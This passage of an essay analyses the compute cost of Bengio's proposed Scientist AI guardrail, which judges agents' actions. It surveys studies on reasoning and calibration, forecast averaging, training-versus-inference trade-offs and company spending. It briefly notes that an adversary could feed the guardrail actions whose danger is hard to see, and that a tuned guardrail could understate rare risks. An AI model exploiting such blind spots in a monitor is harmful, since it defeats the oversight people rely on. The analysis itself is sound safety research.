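Bengio and colleagues guard against one such omission. When a query involves someone's claim, their design requires the Explainer to include the truth of that claim among its statements, but no similar rule could cover facts that nobody has mentioned.

### Longer reasoning and stated confidence

Written reasoning might reduce the network's own errors, for instance by bringing up the payroll program. No trained Predictor exists to test this on, but several groups have measured whether language models state better probabilities when they reason longer.

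*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the most favourable evidence. The researchers compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same base networks, asking each for an answer and the probability that it was right. Across six sets of questions, the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. In a test that held the weights fixed, the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answered a set of factual questions with and without reasoning. Its Brier score improved from 0.365 without reasoning to 0.241 with full reasoning. Its accuracy rose only from 46 to 49 per cent, so most of the improvement came from probabilities that better matched whether its answers were right.

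The content of the reasoning mattered more than its length. When Yoon and colleagues removed the passages in which the model considered alternatives or backtracked, leaving only the argument for its final answer, the score worsened to 0.320. Removing the model's explicit assessments of its confidence made little difference (0.247). Adding "Wait" at the end to make the models continue did not reliably improve calibration. This fits the payroll example, since considering alternatives is how a model would find a possibility it had overlooked.

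Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found the opposite. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 300 statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and asked it to guess the confidence level that the scientists had assigned to each. Its overconfidence grew from 6 to 21 per cent as its thinking budget rose from zero to 384 tokens. Its accuracy rose from 41.7 per cent without reasoning to 45.0 with a small budget, fell to 35.7 at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7 at the maximum of 24,576 tokens.

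This tests how well models guess what experts wrote, and the labels measure the strength of the evidence, not how often such statements turn out true. With 300 statements, the standard error of each accuracy figure is nearly three percentage points, so the early gain may be noise. Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a search engine raised its accuracy from 49 to 89 per cent. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to information matters more than reasoning. But the IPCC prints the labels in its reports, so the model could have found the answers by searching.

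A larger study found little effect either way. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), Hobor, Brcic and colleagues asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Each model gave an estimate and a range that should contain the true value with 95 per cent probability. The ranges contained it between 9 and 44 per cent of the time. Across the nine models that could reason, moving from low to high effort widened the ranges but didn't significantly improve how often they contained the true value. Some models did become more accurate. GPT-5.2's typical error fell from 71 to 39 per cent between low and medium effort, then hardly changed.

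Model size had a clearer effect, as did a statistical correction that takes almost no computation. The ranges from Claude Opus 4.5 contained the true value 43 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the correction, Hobor and colleagues used 30 per cent of the answers to measure how far off each model's ranges typically were, then widened the remaining ranges accordingly. In most cases, the widened ranges contained the true value close to 95 per cent of the time. The correction requires known answers to similar questions, which a guardrail would lack for its most unusual queries.

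Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that calibration improves with a little reasoning and then deteriorates. Their evidence is weak. They tested one 8-billion-parameter model on 47 trick questions at several reasoning budgets, and its calibration error kept falling, from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with heavy reasoning. They also report that the model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by more than 25 percentage points at every budget. These results are inconsistent, because the usual calibration error is never smaller than that gap.

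Some reasoning therefore seems better than none when a model can compare several candidate answers, but the benefit of further reasoning is uncertain. Hobor and colleagues suggest that a model without the relevant knowledge can only recombine what it already has. All these studies assess a model's confidence in one answer or one range, which is only part of a posterior.

### Forecasts of real events

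Forecasting tournaments are closer to a guardrail's task, because the questions concern the future and the score depends on the stated probability. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, in which ten copies of a language model research a question separately. The paper compares ways of combining the ten forecasts on questions from ForecastBench, a public test. The table shows Brier scores, alongside the score of a single forecast in the same comparison.

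| Method | Brier score | Single forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A model picks the best of the ten | 0.1191 | 0.1199 |
| A model reads the ten and writes its own | 0.1168 | 0.1199 |
| Average of the ten | 0.1140 | 0.1182 |
| A model searches for facts to settle disagreements | 0.1125 | 0.1199 |
| Average of the ten, pushed away from 50 per cent | 0.1076 | 0.1182 |

Picking the best forecast, the counterpart of best-of-k, used ten times the computation of a single forecast but barely improved on it. Plain averaging gained about five times as much. Alur and colleagues inspected the models' written reasoning and found that they tend to give outlying opinions too much weight.

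Averaging has to help on this score, because the average Brier score of several forecasts equals the score of their average plus the variance among them. If two forecasts are 40 and 80 per cent and the event happens, their scores are 0.36 and 0.04, or 0.20 on average. The combined forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.16, which is lower by the variance of 0.04. By the same identity, the improvement from 0.1182 to 0.1140 implies that separate runs differed by about 7 percentage points, and that averaging infinitely many would reach only about 0.1135. More runs can't reduce the remaining score, which comes from the events' own uncertainty and from errors that all the runs share.

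The model that searched for facts got slightly below that limit, presumably because searching added information instead of more samples from the same source. On 64 live prediction markets that closed soon after the forecasts, the system scored 0.100 with a search engine and 0.361 without one.

The largest improvement in the table took almost no extra computation. Alur and colleagues multiplied the log-odds of the averaged forecast by √3, which turns 60 per cent into 67 and 85 into 95. This sharpening worked because their forecasts were too cautious. Sharpening would have made the ranges in the study by Hobor and colleagues even worse. The same multiplication turns a 5 per cent risk into 0.6 per cent, so a developer who tuned a guardrail on ordinary news events could improve its average score while making it understate the risks it was meant to report.

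Averaging different models can remove errors that repeated runs of one model share. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) covers 70 forecasters in 16 overlapping comparisons. In 11 of the 16, some weighted average of two weaker models matched or beat the strongest single model. Each comparison had about 70 pairs to choose from, so luck may have contributed. Adding more models to the pair did not consistently help.

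The evidence on longer reasoning is weaker. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), OpenAI's o3-pro, which uses more computation per answer than o3, scored 0.131, slightly better than o3's 0.138. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 0.199, worse than the 0.184 of DeepSeek-V3, the model it was developed from. With standard errors of 0.015 to 0.019, both differences could be due to chance.

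*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT 5.5 at five levels of reasoning effort through a replay of the news from January to March 2026. The model proposed possible outcomes for 330 questions and gave each outcome a probability, so the score covered more of the distribution than a single yes-or-no forecast does. Accuracy and a version of the Brier score both improved up to the second-highest level of effort and then levelled off. A full run at the highest level took about 3,700 turns and 12.4 million tokens, or nearly 38,000 tokens per question. In that run, the model gave the right outcome the highest probability 25 per cent of the time. In 27 per cent of its wrong final predictions, it gave the wrong outcome a probability of at least one half.

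At higher effort the model also ran many more searches, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more reasoning from the effect of reading more search results. In another test, letting the model search freely doubled its accuracy compared with a single search for the question's title. A guardrail could gain accuracy this way only if it could look up the relevant facts.

Training can improve probabilities too. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) used several scoring rules as rewards in reinforcement learning, and every trained version had a lower Brier score and calibration error than the base model. The rule also affected how much the models wrote. One version generated about seven times as many tokens during training as another, with the same number of steps and attempts, so a better score after training may come partly from extra computation per query.

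### Which probabilities the evidence covers

Researchers have measured the trade-off best for posteriors where prior times likelihood has a known formula, as with black-hole mergers. Importance weights then show how much accuracy each extra sample adds. For yes-or-no events that resolve within months, researchers have separate measurements of roughly how much ten forecasts improve on one, and high reasoning effort on low. None of these forecasting studies varied training compute and test-time compute together to find which combinations reach the same Brier score, as Jones did for playing strength in Hex. Hobor and colleagues came nearest by varying model size and reasoning effort, but the companies that make the models don't publish their sizes.

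The trade-off is an assumption for small probabilities of serious harm, because errors in those probabilities barely change average scores. If a system reported 0.01 per cent for every action whose true risk was 1 per cent, its expected Brier score on those actions would worsen by about 0.0001, a fortieth of the improvement Alur and colleagues got by averaging ten forecasts.

The formula for sampling such forecasts also applies to checking them directly. A researcher needs about 9,900 cases with known outcomes to confirm, to within 10 per cent, that events with a stated risk of 1 per cent happen 1 per cent of the time. For a risk of one in 10,000, the researcher needs about a million. *FutureSim* had 330 questions across all subjects. The cases would also have to be actions that someone allowed, since blocked actions have no outcome.

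## The total bill for training and for all the queries

A developer who wants low-cost answers has to consider what training and all the queries cost together, not just the price of one query. Write T for training compute, N for the number of queries the system will answer in its lifetime, and t for the test-time compute each one takes. The total is

C = T + N·t

In Hex, ten times more training replaced about fifteen times as much search at the same playing strength, which gives t = K·T^(−1.18). Substituting this gives

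C = T + N·K·T^(−1.18)

Extra training raises the first term and lowers the second. The sum is smallest where one more operation of training saves exactly one operation over all the queries. Setting the derivative to zero gives

T = 1.18·N·t

so at the cheapest mix, training costs 1.18 times as much as all the queries together. Because t itself depends on T, the best T grows as N^(1/2.18), a little more slowly than the square root of the number of queries. A hundred times more queries justify about 8 times more training, and that training cuts the cost of each query about twelvefold.

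A 9×9 player rated −500 can be trained with 10^15 operations and use 10^9 per move. That mix minimizes total compute over a lifetime of about 850,000 moves. Over 85 million moves, the best mix for the same rating is 8.3 × 10^15 operations for training and 8.3 × 10^7 per move for search. Including training, the average per move is 2.2 × 10^9 operations for the shorter lifetime and 1.8 × 10^8 for the longer one.

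The bug in Jones's tree search makes the exponent uncertain, but the rule doesn't depend on it much. If the true value were anywhere from 0.9 to 1.5, the best amount of training compute would be 0.9 to 1.5 times the compute used for queries, and a hundred times more queries would justify between 6 and 11 times more training. Training twice or half as much as the rule recommends also raises total compute by only about 30 per cent.

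### What a low price per query costs

On this account, training a network to reduce the compute needed per query lowers total compute only if there are enough queries. Someone with a single position to analyse would use less compute by searching that position than by training a strong network first.

The compute needed to answer a query also stops falling once the query takes one forward pass. Suppose the mix of training and search that minimizes total compute for a million moves includes a 64-node search. Replacing all of that search takes about 34 times as much training, which minimizes total compute only at about 2.2 billion moves. Past that volume, more training can't reduce the compute per answer, because the same network still needs one forward pass for every move. The training compute per move keeps shrinking toward zero, so total compute grows in proportion to the number of moves.

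A pass through a larger network costs more, too. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, works through the arithmetic for language models in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Pre-training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, and deployment compute to the number of parameters times the number of tokens the model processes in use. The parameters appear in both. The standard recipe divides a tenfold increase in training evenly between a larger network and more text, so the network grows by a factor of √10 and every pass costs about 3.2 times as much. If the system already answers in one pass, training it this way improves the answers but makes each query dearer. (Jones's exchange rate already allows for this, because it counts operations and not passes.)

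Ord's example is a model with 10^12 parameters, trained on 10^13 tokens, that writes 1,000 tokens per answer. He roughly estimates that deployment compute overtakes pre-training compute after 10 billion answers. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating one, which raises the threshold to 30 billion answers, or 30 per user for a company with a billion users.

A developer can reduce the compute needed per pass by training a smaller network on more text. A network one tenth the size, trained on ten times the text, takes the same compute to train and a tenth as much per pass. Companies already do this. Llama-2-7B was trained on about 290 tokens per parameter and Gemma 2 9B on about 890, while the usual rule for minimizing training compute is 20.

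For models that users will sample repeatedly, the Train-to-Test laws of Roberts and colleagues favor even smaller, more heavily trained networks. Their calculation finds the best network for a given limit on training compute and a separate limit on compute per query, but it doesn't determine how large either limit should be. They compared small and large models under the same two limits, so the small models' advantage holds at any number of queries. Fine-tuning somewhat reduced the recommended amount of overtraining, because heavily trained models are harder to fine-tune.

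This advice doesn't fit Scientist AI well. If Bengio and Hu are right that the inference machine has to be large, a small network sampled many times may repeat the same errors, and there will be no verifier to pick out the correct sample.

### Why the two budgets tend to be similar

The Hex result is a special case of an argument that Ege Erdil made in 2024 in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks computing trends, and "inference" here means running the trained model.) Suppose that β orders of magnitude of training compute can replace α orders of magnitude of inference compute. The cheapest mix then gives training a share of

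α / (α + β)

Hex has α = 1.18 and β = 1, so training gets 54 per cent of the total compute. For language models, Erdil takes the trade-off between training and inference compute to be roughly one for one, which means an even split. A laboratory that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could get the same performance with 10 units for each, a total of 20 instead of 101.

The result is fairly robust. One budget would be ten times the other only if a tenfold increase in training compute replaced either ten orders of magnitude of inference compute or a tenth of one. None of the surveyed techniques comes close to either rate. Repeated sampling with a verifier that uses little compute has one of the most lopsided exchange rates, with up to six orders of magnitude of inference compute replacing three of training compute, and training would still be two thirds of the total under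 the rule.

Erdil mainly worries that the known trade-offs may "run out of steam". A company could train as much as is useful, reduce the compute per query to its minimum, and still use most of its compute on queries because it has so many. His argument also assumes that developers can foresee demand. In the Hex example, a developer who planned for 850,000 moves and got 85 million would use 5.6 times the minimum total compute, unless it retrained. One who made the opposite mistake would use 4.5 times the minimum. Levi's advice to keep training until extra tries stop becoming more effective has a similar limitation, because it doesn't consider whether there will be enough queries to justify the training.

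### What AI companies spend

Reported spending looks roughly balanced between developing models and running them. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $3 billion on compute for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. For 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports a roughly even split at OpenAI between inference and research and development. Anthropic's 2025 figures are about $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for inference, a ratio of 1.5, according to Epoch AI's calculations from reporting by The Information.

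These ratios are close to the 1.18 from Hex, but they measure something different, because research and development includes experiments and models that never reach the public. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* covers OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. If a company spent equal amounts on R&D and inference, and final training runs took, say, a third of the R&D budget, inference would cost three times as much as the final runs. Which comparison is right depends on whether failed experiments count as part of the cost of the successful model. A developer trying a new recipe like Scientist AI's would probably have to pay for many failed experiments.

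Growth also distorts the comparison. Epoch AI estimates that running GPT-5 and the models OpenAI offered alongside it took about $4 billion of inference compute between August and December 2025, more than twice what OpenAI spent on inference in all of 2024. Much of one year's training therefore serves the next year's queries. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but this figure combines training and use. The published figures are therefore compatible with balanced spending but are a weak test of it.

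### Search and sampling inside the training bill

Some training compute is test-time compute that the developer ran in advance. Jones's Hex agents ran a 64-node search for every move of self-play, which takes about 64 forward passes. Learning from the resulting position takes a forward and a backward pass, which together use about as much compute as three forward passes. If the algorithm trains on each position once, search accounts for 64/67 of the arithmetic, or about 95 per cent. Training on each position four times would lower the share to 84 per cent. Neumann and Gros's agents ran 2,000 forward passes for each backward pass, so search's share would be above 99 per cent.

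The T in the Hex calculation includes these searches, so the rule for finding the mix that uses the least total compute doesn't change. But the compute usually needed to fit a network to a fixed dataset is a poor guide to the compute needed to amortize a search. In Hex, the total was more than twenty times the compute used for fitting.

For reinforcement learning on language models, the same count gives a much smaller share. Generating a token takes one forward pass and training on it takes the equivalent of three, so generation takes about a quarter of the arithmetic if every token is used once. If the developer discards half of the answers because the model learns nothing from a group that is all right or all wrong, generation's share rises to 40 per cent. Its share of the chips' time is probably higher than its share of the arithmetic, since tokens have to be generated one after another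 and the chips often wait for data from memory.

This training replaces less test-time compute than the search-based training in Hex did. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) compared two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. A hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised o1's score on AIME problems from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent. The score rose about half as fast with reinforcement learning, so a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning helps only about as much as a threefold increase in test-time compute, and a 10,000-fold increase helps about as much as a hundredfold one. The table shows which mix of training and test-time compute uses the least compute in total at each exchange rate. In the last row, the training budget covers reinforcement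 learning only.

| Exchange | Test-time compute that tenfold training replaces | Best training budget, as a multiple of all queries | Extra training justified by 100 times more queries | Fall in cost per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 15-fold | 1.18 | 8-fold | 12-fold |
| Erdil's rule of thumb | 10-fold | 1 | 10-fold | 10-fold |
| Reinforcement learning | 3-fold | 0.5 | 22-fold | 5-fold |

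Scaling up reinforcement learning was efficient at first because it started from so little compute. Ord gives the example of a tenfold increase from o1 to o3, which might have raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pre-training. If so, the increase saved compute overall once the queries would otherwise have used more than about 14 per cent as much compute as pre-training. A chart from xAI suggests that Grok 4, released in July 2025, used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. From that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training compute from 2 to 11 times that of pre-training, and it saves compute overall only if the queries would otherwise use more than about 13.5 times as much compute as pre-training.

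Ord's exchange rate comes from slopes on a few company charts, mostly for one mathematics test. Better training methods could improve the rate, but it may also worsen as training continues. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted S-shaped curves to experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. On such a curve, each further tenfold increase in training compute gains less as performance approaches a ceiling. Models have improved a great deal since Ord wrote, but companies rarely publish how much of a gain came from reinforcement learning and how much from longer reasoning, so these gains don't show whether the exchange rate has improved or worsened.

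Bengio expects a Scientist AI to take about as much compute to train as a current model. That baseline depends on how much reinforcement learning current training includes. If reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pre-training, the total is twice that of pre-training alone, and a Scientist AI that needed no reinforcement learning could use the difference to evaluate latent statements. This would allow only three extra evaluations per record, each as long as the record, because pre-training on a record takes as much compute as three forward passes over it.

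Scientist AI's slower mode needs far more than three evaluations, since 20 samples of five statements each take 120. If every training record needed that many, training would take about 41 times as much compute as pre-training, or 20 times the doubled budget. Reusing the computation for the shared context would reduce this, as would applying the procedure to only a fraction of the records. The estimate that the compute will be similar could well be right, but only if training uses the Explainer sparingly.

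### When one query in a hundred is hard

So far every query has cost the same. Suppose instead that 99 per cent of queries cost 1 unit each and the remaining 1 per cent cost 1,000. The average is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99

and the hard 1 per cent takes 91 per cent of the compute. A spread this wide is not far-fetched. Ord's Forethought essay gives the same range, with 1,000 times the normal compute for a deep mathematics problem and the normal amount for an intuitive one.

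Hard queries use most of the query compute, so measuring only the typical query, which takes one pass, would give the misleading impression that amortization had worked. Halving the number of hard queries would cut total query compute by 45 per cent, while halving the compute used by easy ones would cut it by less than 5 per cent. Easy queries that already take the minimum of one pass can't be improved, so they don't count when setting the best training budget. At the Hex exchange rate, the developer should spend 1.18 times as much compute on training as on the hard queries, provided that training reduces the compute those queries need. If they are hard in the way that finding a cryptographic key is hard, more training won't help.

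The system also has to detect which queries are hard, and false alarms add a lot of computation. The first test in the workflow by Li and colleagues is designed to flag about 5 per cent of ordinary datasets. If 5 per cent of the easy queries here went to the slow method by mistake, the average would rise from 11 units to about 60. A stricter test would avoid most of that increase, but more hard queries would get only a quick answer.

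The other obvious way to save computation is to cap every query at 100 units, which would reduce the average from 11 units to 2. The savings would come entirely from the hard queries, each of which would get a tenth of the computation it needed.

### The running cost of a guardrail

A guardrail has to judge every action an agent proposes, so its N is at least as large as the agent's. High volume makes heavy training worthwhile, which favours amortized inference. If one guardrail served the agents of many companies and judged a hundred times as many actions, its developer could justify about eight times more training at the Hex rate.

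Even the quick judgement takes substantial compute. Suppose the agent writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning for each action and the guardrail is a network of the same size. Reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one, though reading finishes sooner because a network can read many tokens at once. A guardrail that reads everything once therefore doubles the compute used per action. If it read only a 200-token description of the action, it would add just 10 per cent, but it would lack the written steps that make difficult work checkable in a single pass.

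Sampling takes more compute than reading. If the guardrail reuses what it has computed for the context, and each of its 120 evaluations adds 50 tokens, it processes another 6,000 tokens per action. Reading and sampling together then take four times the agent's own compute. If the guardrail sampled for only 1 per cent of actions, sampling would add just 3 per cent to the compute used for reading. Sampling is therefore practical if most actions are plainly harmless and the system can identify them.

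Thorough investigations would take much more compute. With the uneven mix above, and one unit equal to a reading of the 2,000 tokens, the hard 1 per cent of actions would get two million tokens each, and the guardrail would use eleven times as much compute as the agent. Anthropic had $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, as Forlini reports. If half of its $5.6 billion compute bill for that quarter had gone to running agents, a guardrail that read everything once would have added $2.8 billion, or about a quarter of revenue. A guardrail that used eleven times as much compute as the agents would have added about $31 billion, far more than the company's revenue.

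Bengio also wants the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it checks. If an agent owes much of its capability to long reasoning, the guardrail would have to reason at similar length or be trained more to match it. Ord estimates that one early reasoning model used chains of thought about 30 times longer than its base model's. Making up for a thirtyfold difference in test-time compute would take about 18 times as much training at the Hex rate, or about 900 times as much reinforcement learning at Ord's rate. Either would be far more than "about as much as ordinary training".

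The guardrail can avoid some of this computation because it only has to judge whether the agent's plan would cause harm, not invent the plan. Bengio also thinks that a model specialized in predicting harm could be smaller, which would reduce the compute needed for every pass. But these savings are most reliable on actions whose danger is easy to see, and an adversary can deliberately send the guardrail actions whose danger is hard to see. If one action in ten were hard instead of one in a hundred, the average compute per action would rise from 11 units to 101, and the operator would have to supply the extra compute, refuse the hard actions or accept quick answers about them.
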